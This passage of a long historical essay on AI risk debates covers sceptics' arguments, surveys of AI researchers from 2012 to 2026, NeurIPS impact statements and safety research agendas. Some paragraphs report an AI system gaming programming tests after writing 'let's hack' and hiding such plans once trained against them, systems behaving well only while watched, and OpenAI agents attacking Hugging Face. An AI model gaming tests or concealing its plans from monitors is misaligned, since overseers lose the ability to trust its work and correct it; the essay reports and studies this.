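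By 2026 the charge that companies profit from fear had spread well beyond Gebru's circle. In New Delhi, Ng accused the companies of seeking publicity, investment and regulations that would block free competing models. LeCun calls the centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will determine what information people see. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings "cheap" and "made up".

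Companies may well have such motives, but a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, and sceptics have interests too. Huang sells chips to these companies, which would buy fewer if they slowed down. The accusation also fits some of the evidence poorly. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Altman called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced systems. Unlike signing the 2023 sentence, a slowdown would require some sacrifice from their own companies, although a coordinated slowdown might also protect their lead.

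### An ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades after buying them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and way of working.

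Suppose a new drug takes three years of laboratory research and seven years of clinical trials. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the trials take as long as before, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think these delays give people time to adapt, and that organisations will not hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones. They recommend making society more resilient rather than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

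People usually reply that AI research may have fewer delays than medicine, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research without asking a hospital or a regulator, though it still needs computers and time for experiments. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, also warned in late 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and then improve themselves beyond human abilities.

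Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the point about timing. Late in 2025, they and several people who expect much faster change published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on a long timeline for building and deploying such systems.

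The attack on Hugging Face exposed another limit to the argument, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and slow adoption by customers could not have protected anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about resilience holds up better, since stronger defences would make a company safer from both rogue agents and human criminals.

### AGI as a goal

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues object to AGI as a goal and describe six traps that they say researchers fall into by pursuing it. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is the "goal lottery", in which researchers may adopt a goal because of funding and circumstances rather than its merits. A third is "generality debt", in which researchers put off deciding what a system should be general at,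 and for whom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them.

Companies can answer that general systems have proved useful, and that one model can now do work that used to need dozens of separate programs. Russell would add that loose terminology does not make a capable machine safe. Both replies are fair, but neither answers the main complaint, because researchers who cannot agree on what they are trying to build will find it hard to say when they have succeeded. The researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 disagreed about whether AGI already existed, even though the pollsters had given them a definition.

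This objection depends the least on timelines, and the confusion it describes has become more visible. Its advice has had little influence on the companies, which are still pursuing AGI. Even LeCun, who thinks their approach is wrong, hopes to reach human-level intelligence. Of these objections, only this one would make Russell's question unnecessary, because researchers who gave up the goal would not need to plan for reaching it.

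### Two communities

The camps differ socially as well as intellectually. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the worried side as a community that grew out of the study of existential risk and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Members of the community meet on web forums, get advice from careers organisations that share their priorities, forecast when advanced AI will arrive, and enter research prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities both recruit people and produce knowledge, so the community's moral convictions and its claims about AI reinforce each other.

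This helps explain how the two sides can talk past each other. A newcomer who joins through the forums will meet arguments about instrumental convergence early, while someone who enters through research on algorithmic bias is more likely to start with a court or welfare office using a bad system. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the gap in 2025 using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. More than 80% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between them.

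Swoboda and colleagues note that scholars have published extensive analyses of existential risk, while sceptics have mostly replied in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. Academics who study the sceptics sometimes take sides from the start. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, for example, sort sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Readers who already agree with them may find this useful, but few sceptics are likely to feel that their arguments have been considered fairly.

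LeCun uses the social explanation as an argument. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, and that its followers in the laboratories suffer from paranoia. Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an adherent, although he and many of Anthropic's founding staff have attended the movement's events. A close-knit group with shared funding can persuade itself of things that outsiders doubt, but so can company laboratories and academic departments. The social explanation also does not account for Hinton or Bengio, who reached their conclusions after decades in the same mainstream research community as LeCun.

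## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2012 to 2026

Most AI researchers have never said publicly whether they think their work endangers humanity. People who sign open letters are self-selected, and LeCun, Hinton and Bengio may not be typical of the field. Since 2012, several pollsters have asked lesser-known researchers Michie's old questions.

### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know how opinion was distributed, since some people feared superintelligence and others considered it science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts set later. They also asked respondents to assume that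 HLMI would exist one day and assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (existential catastrophe).

| Group | Replied | Response rate | Median year for an even chance of HLMI | Average chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| People at two meetings on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
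| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The figures in the bottom row depend heavily on how many people from each group replied. People who had attended the AGI meetings were the most likely to reply and made up 42% of the respondents. They rated an existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream, but only 29 of them replied.

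### One poll and two headlines

Bostrom used these results in *Superintelligence*, but Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016, on Etzioni's behalf, AAAI asked its 193 fellows, who are senior researchers it has honoured, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

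Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two answers and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied AI governance, and Russell replied in the same magazine with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect at 15% or more. Dafoe and Russell also objected to treating "more than 25 years" as unforeseeable.

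The earlier poll illustrates their second objection. The most-cited authors' median date for HLMI was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's survey. A fellow who agreed with them, and was very worried about what would happen in 2050, had to tick the same box as one who expected superintelligence in 2500. Etzioni's figures could also be added up to report that three quarters of the fellows who replied expected machines far more intelligent than the best human minds. Both headlines would be arithmetically correct, but neither would show whether the fellows were worried, because they had only been asked when they expected superintelligence.

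### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues since 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its page for the latest survey, describes that survey as the largest at the time, but the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

| Date of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
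|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date for machines that can do every task moved 19 years earlier over eight years. Most of the shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, so even the newest row predates the events of 2026.

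The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was even wider in the earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 105 in 2022. Differences in wording do not obviously explain this gap. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used very similar wording for both questions and told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random to different people, so the gap doesn't require any individual respondent to be inconsistent. The preceding questions may explain part of it. People asked about occupations start by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case in mind when they give a date for all occupations. People asked about tasks go straight to a general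 definition.

Whether human-level AI appears to be getting closer or further away can depend on the question researchers are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecast for when AI could do every task moved two years earlier, while their forecast for when it could do every occupation moved 26 years later.

The wording of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people in which year the chance will reach 50%, and asks others how likely the event is within a given number of years. The second group's answers consistently imply later dates. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer into one curve, so the published year depends partly on how many people were asked each version.

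AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Its reanalysis of the 2023 survey combines answers about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is more useful for planning, because a plan would need to work if full automation arrives in twenty years and still be in force if it takes eighty.

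### What the extinction figures mean

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines about the 2023 results were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was a median, so half of the respondents gave at least 5% and half gave 5% or less. It also covered outcomes other than extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38% came from a question that asked people to divide 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The other questions asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, and at least 41% of the people who answered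 each one gave 10% or more. One asked about future advances in AI in general, another added a limit of a hundred years, and a third, which produced the 51%, asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI.

The median estimate was 10% for extinction from loss of control but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. The narrower question gave people a specific story to imagine, which often makes an event seem more likely.

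In the December 2024 survey, the median for the general question rose to 10%. Portfolio reports an average of 18.3% for that question, well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. It also reports that, across all three direct questions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. He cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The respondents did disagree on the number, but agreement on it may not be needed. Few people would board an aeroplane with either a 1% or a 25% chance of crashing, so they would not need to know which figure was right.

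The comparison with the aeroplane assumes that respondents who typed 1% meant one chance in a hundred. Some may have meant only "very unlikely", and might just as readily have answered one in a million. Few AI researchers have practice in telling small probabilities apart, so the low answers are probably the least reliable.

### Who answers

Only about one in ten researchers replied to the latest survey, so it matters whether the worried ones were more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by Grace, gives several reasons to think they did not distort the 2023 results much:

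- The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".
- AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who do not care about the subject.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left in disgust when they came to extinction.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of machines smarter than people had been a particular interest of theirs.
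- People who had given these effects little or very little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else.

The last point is the strongest, because someone who barely remembers thinking about superhuman machines is unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to warn others about them.

Grace acknowledges some bias in who responded, and knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of disaster. The two groups' lower response rates therefore bias the results in opposite directions.

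In the latest survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered a direct question gave at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Even if everyone else would have given a lower figure, which is very unlikely, hundreds of researchers who publish in the leading venues would still take the danger seriously. Grace similarly argues that the surveys are valuable because even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

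The surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, so a survey with more company staff would probably produce earlier dates. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group was too small and selective to estimate a percentage for the whole field.

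### Are AI researchers good at forecasting?

Knowing how to train a neural network does not make somebody good at predicting when machines will surpass people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasts, points out that nobody has a track record on this question because it has never been settled. It also suggests that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Researchers moved their date for HLMI by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so at least one of the two answers was badly wrong.

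Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for specialists in AI risk. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust their lower extinction figure, but the Olympiad result shows that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI. One result is not enough to establish which group is better at predicting extinction.

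By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. The experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. The forecasts used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

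Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave this a median probability of 80%, counting AGI as having arrived if most of the panel would agree that it existed. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of the 80%. They would reach an even chance only in a later year, so the experts are more cautious than the headline date suggests.

The institute also asked for forecasts that could be checked sooner. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a system could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by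 2028, and the median member of the public expected it by 2037.

The experts' two answers imply that progress will slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate systems would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect slower progress after 2026, or they may not have checked their answers against each other.

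The institute misreported one of its own forecasts when it announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It treated 23% as the chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. That share and the chance of the scenario can be very different. If every expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 23%, even if every expert also thinks those colleagues will be wrong. The institute changed its wording after a reader complained.

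### Familiarity and concern

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about catastrophic risk. Of those who responded, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the researchers the survey hoped to reach replied. The question's wording also makes the 36% hard to compare with AI Impacts' figures. Someone could call a catastrophe "plausible" at a probability of 1%, while some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war. The result does show that some language researchers were concerned before their own field produced the systems that alarmed Hinton.

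In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their opinions and their knowledge of safety research. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that Russell and LeCun had debated in 2019. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with safety research ideas like this one.

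Field thinks explaining the basic concepts better would help, which assumes that ignorance keeps people from worrying. That may be true, since someone who doesn't know the coffee robot example may think AI would be dangerous only if it hated us. But concern can also come first. A researcher who is already anxious is more likely to read about safety and learn its vocabulary than one who finds the idea silly. Some people may also pick up both the terms and the worry from the community they joined.

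AI Impacts' results are evidence against a strong effect of ignorance. If learning about the subject made people worried, researchers who had thought little about it should have given a lower median, but they did not. However, the two surveys measured different things, because a person can think a lot about superhuman machines without hearing the phrase "instrumental convergence". To separate cause from effect, someone would have to teach the arguments to randomly chosen researchers and see whether their answers changed.

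### More safety research, without a consensus on catastrophe

AI researchers seldom name extinction as their main concern. When another survey let more than 4,000 of them answer in their own words, only 3% did so, according to Portfolio. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, and 46% said the same of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts were asked to choose the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, though only 26.8% chose it.

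The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked whether Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective pointed to an important problem. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. This is close to Russell's complaint that people accept the argument and go back to work.

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. The 2024 figure is the best available estimate of how much of the field wants more work on safety, if those who replied are typical. AI Impacts defines safety research broadly as work mainly meant to reduce the risks of AI, including work on policy and on making systems easier to understand, so a respondent who worries only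 about unreliable medical software could want more of it.

Many researchers who want more safety research do not expect a catastrophe. If 72% want more of it and 49% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 10%, at least 21% must hold both views. They may be following the insurance argument that Russell and his colleagues made in 2015, or thinking of other dangers.

There is no similar majority for slowing AI development. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said a slower pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said a faster one and 29% said the current one. The share who wanted development to go much slower had grown from 5% to 9%. Playtech reports that almost 40% of respondents in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, although nearly half expected AI to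 be good for humanity in the long run. AI Impacts asks what society should prioritize, so researchers can support more safety research without intending to do it themselves.

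## Conferences and scientific bodies take up consequences, 2018 to 2025

Researchers who tell a pollster that safety deserves more attention may never mention it in their own papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and noted every quality that the writers treated as desirable.

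The writers valued performance in 96 of the 100 papers and novelty in 77. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and 17 named one without explaining how the work related to it. The other 15 explained the connection, four of them rigorously. Ninety-eight papers contained nothing about possible harm. Of the other two, one mentioned it in passing and one discussed it.

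Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because these show what the field rewards, so the figures may not hold for the average paper. Much-cited papers also tend to describe general methods, whose inventors may not know who will use them. But this uncertainty doesn't explain why writers named a social need in 32 papers and a possible harm in only two.

### The NeurIPS rule

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require researchers to discuss the bad effects of their work as well as the good ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes their comparison with a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of a treatment and ignores its side effects.

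For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and "future societal consequences", both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. People doing very theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

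Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words and the average 169. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers overall and in 25% of theory papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. This statement alone raised the average for the 35 papers on language from 223 words to 340.

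Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed a small group of researchers and found that most had spent under two hours on their broader impact statement.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements in random order and counted the subjects that came up.

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
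| Privacy | 19% |
| Whether people can interpret the system | 10% |
| The environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on the media | 6% |

Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned when the effects might occur, and the writers rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. Human-level AI and loss of control are not among the subjects Nanayakkara and colleagues identified. Some writers may have raised them, but apparently too rarely to form a category.

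The rule changed what people wrote. Two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harm, while 80% of the 2020 statements contained at least one synonym for "negative". Counting synonyms is crude because machine-learning researchers also use "negative" as a technical term, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

A rule that applies to one paper at a time is poorly suited to Russell's question, though. One group wrote that their method improved existing capabilities without introducing "a radical new capability", so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. That may well be true of their method. But if 100 such papers each make training 5% more efficient, together they make it about 130 times more efficient, and all 100 groups can still truthfully write that they introduced nothing radical. If human-level AI arrives through thousands of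 small improvements, hardly any of the researchers responsible will have had a reason to mention it in their papers.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One item asks whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society. It doesn't ask about benefits, which researchers already described without encouragement. The discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements, but authors could use that page for another experiment instead. They could also put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which Ashurst and colleagues expected would make it harder to track what people wrote.

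### Two agendas for more capable systems

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for researchers who already cared about human survival and wanted to know what to work on. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. That supports the milder form of Russell's complaint, even though he and his colleagues briefly considered superhuman machines in their own agenda.

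Their argument does not depend on human-level AI. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if nobody could stop or reverse the change. A system might become prepotent by doing science better than people, copying itself faster than they can react, or manipulating them into giving up control. It would not have to be more intelligent overall than people. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer, because it only has to get past the immune system.

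They get from prepotence to extinction in four steps.

1. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, which includes breathable air, liquid water, tolerable temperatures and complex food. Machines can already work under the sea and on Mars.
2. A prepotent technology would, by definition, change the whole planet in a way that people could not undo.
3. Many of the possible changes, if they continued for long enough, would destroy at least one of the conditions that people need.
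4. An arbitrary prepotent system would therefore most likely make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

The third step depends on the number of conditions. If there are ten, and the change has an independent 10% chance of destroying each, the chance that all ten remain is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. People would probably die out even though each danger was small.

The word "arbitrary" in the last step is the weak point. Nobody would choose an AI system at random, and a system that its designers had successfully taught to keep people alive would protect all ten conditions at once, so the chances would not be independent. Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They write that the real probability depends on how much care researchers take, but do not say how much would be enough.

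ARCHES describes 29 research directions, arranged by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. The directions for one person and one machine include learning the person's preferences and making shutdown work reliably. Those for several people in charge of one machine include ways to share control over whether it runs. Critch and Krueger think work on one person and one machine will not be enough, because others will soon copy any useful system and many groups will want a say in how a powerful one behaves. They also consider how each kind of research could do harm, and write that keeping only directions with no possible bad side effects would have left "a very empty document".

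Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, addressed machine-learning researchers in general. The four of them worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, and they asked for research on four problems:

- making systems withstand attacks and rare events ("robustness")
- detecting misuse and abilities that nobody knew a system had ("monitoring")
- giving systems objectives that reflect what people value ("alignment")
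- using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by the institutions that direct them ("systemic safety").

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that larger models may cause harm because they acquire abilities that their designers did not plan. GPT-3, for example, learned some arithmetic although nobody had specifically trained it to. A company cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and testing may not reveal everything. If people reward a system whenever they approve of its behaviour, deceiving them may earn more approval than doing the job properly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was watching and behaved differently afterwards, and Volkswagen cars designed to get round emissions tests. Bostrom's treacherous turn had been a thought experiment, but in these cases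 much simpler systems did behave well only during a test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers practise by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether their colleagues' methods detect it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect competition to solve the problem. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people. They also argue against waiting, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. This argument was much more convincing in 2021, when companies were already building the large models that worried them, than in 1972, when McCarthy could have replied that safety work should start early in a design but nobody had one yet.

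Critch and Krueger ask what research might prevent human extinction, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask which weaknesses of existing models will get worse. Researchers who start from existing models can test now whether a method works, but they can easily overlook a danger that no single model exhibits, such as thousands of separately owned systems interacting in ways that none of their owners intended.

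### How much AI research concerns safety

About 2% of AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, according to the best available estimate. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory gave this figure in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), after using software to classify the articles, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

Because so few articles concern safety, small classification errors can distort the count. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 articles concern safety, and that software finds 80% of them but wrongly includes 1% of the others. It will count 160 articles correctly and 98 wrongly, so safety will appear to make up 2.6% of the total, and more than a third of the articles counted will be about something else. The count also depends on how safety research is defined. A paper on making image recognition more reliable may be included even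 if its author has never thought about human-level AI. A count of published articles also misses work that companies keep to themselves and much of what safety researchers post on web forums.

The NeurIPS papers allow a rough check of how much research concerned safety. Ashurst and colleagues report that authors filed 77 of the 1,898 papers from 2020, or 4%, under the social aspects of machine learning. That heading also covers subjects such as fairness, but some authors probably filed safety papers under deep learning or reinforcement learning. The true share could well be half or twice the estimate, and it would still be small. Nobody knows what the right share would be, but such a small one makes it understandable that most of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research.

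### AAAI asks about AGI

AAAI convened a new panel on the future of AI for a 2025 report, sixteen years after members of its first panel had suggested reassuring the public. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the report, which covers 17 topics and was led by Francesca Rossi, the association's outgoing president. It has a five-page chapter on ethics and safety and a six-page chapter on AGI (AAAI, 2025). The new panel had a broader purpose than the 2009 panel. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) quotes the new panel's aim as defining trends and research challenges in making AI "more capable and reliable".

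The panel also surveyed other researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report and 475 people answered the survey. Of the respondents, 67% were in academia and 53% were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked for companies.

In the best-known result, reported by TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Russell, whom AAAI had left out in 2009, contributed to the report. He criticised vast investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results.

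People can doubt that scaling will work without thinking that AGI is far away. Somebody who expected a new method to produce AGI within two years would also have answered "unlikely". The figure also may not reflect opinion at the companies that were doing the scaling. About 90 of the 475 respondents worked for companies, and if everyone answered the question, about 114 did not call success unlikely. Every company researcher in the survey could therefore have disagreed with the majority.

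The survey also asked what the field should aim for. Van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. Most people who want AGI presumably also want its risks to be acceptable, so the 23% figure is a little surprising.

About 70% nevertheless opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people had a way to make it fully safe and controllable. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% wanted an acceptable balance of risks to come first and also opposed a halt. Those views are consistent if researchers can make systems safer only by continuing to build them. "Fully" safe is also a demanding condition, which even aeroplanes do not meet. Someone could oppose this halt but support a pause after a serious accident, or until systems passed a particular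 test, so the answers do not show whether most respondents would have accepted a different condition for stopping.

AAAI's position had changed less than the difference in tone suggests. The 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and in 2025 most respondents doubted that the leading method would reach AGI. But the 2025 doubt was much narrower, because it concerned one method rather than the outcome, and it gave no reason to tell the public not to worry. AAAI had also stopped treating the subject as something outsiders had forced on it. That December, members of the report team began a series of video discussions, starting with AGI.

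### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark were on the planning committee. The resulting agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers three kinds of work: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and correcting them after release.

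Much of it would have been familiar to Russell's co-authors of 2015. It distinguishes building a system correctly from building the right system, and it recommends research on assistance games. But its contributors could now take some of their examples from real systems. Amodei and colleagues had imagined a robot that blinded itself so as not to see a mess. By 2025 a real system had written "let's hack" and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems, and it learned to hide such plans when its developer trained it not to make them.

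The participants agreed on what to study but not on how dangerous AI was. They defined AGI and superintelligence, which the 2015 open letter had avoided mentioning, and included a section on losing control of advanced systems. That section quotes an international report in which experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not escape human control, but disagreed about whether people would lose control in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, while others thought it likely. The participants proposed estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of control is to succeed, which would give the two sides something to discuss besides their intuitions.

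They also described the "evidence dilemma" that has run through this history. Early precautions may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to prepare. The geneticists at Asilomar had chosen to act early. The Singapore participants recommended methods from nuclear safety and aviation for assessing the risk of accidents that have not yet happened, and noted that AI developers did not yet use them widely. They hoped that rival companies would share safety findings, as Boeing and Airbus do. They left out policy and wrote that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient.

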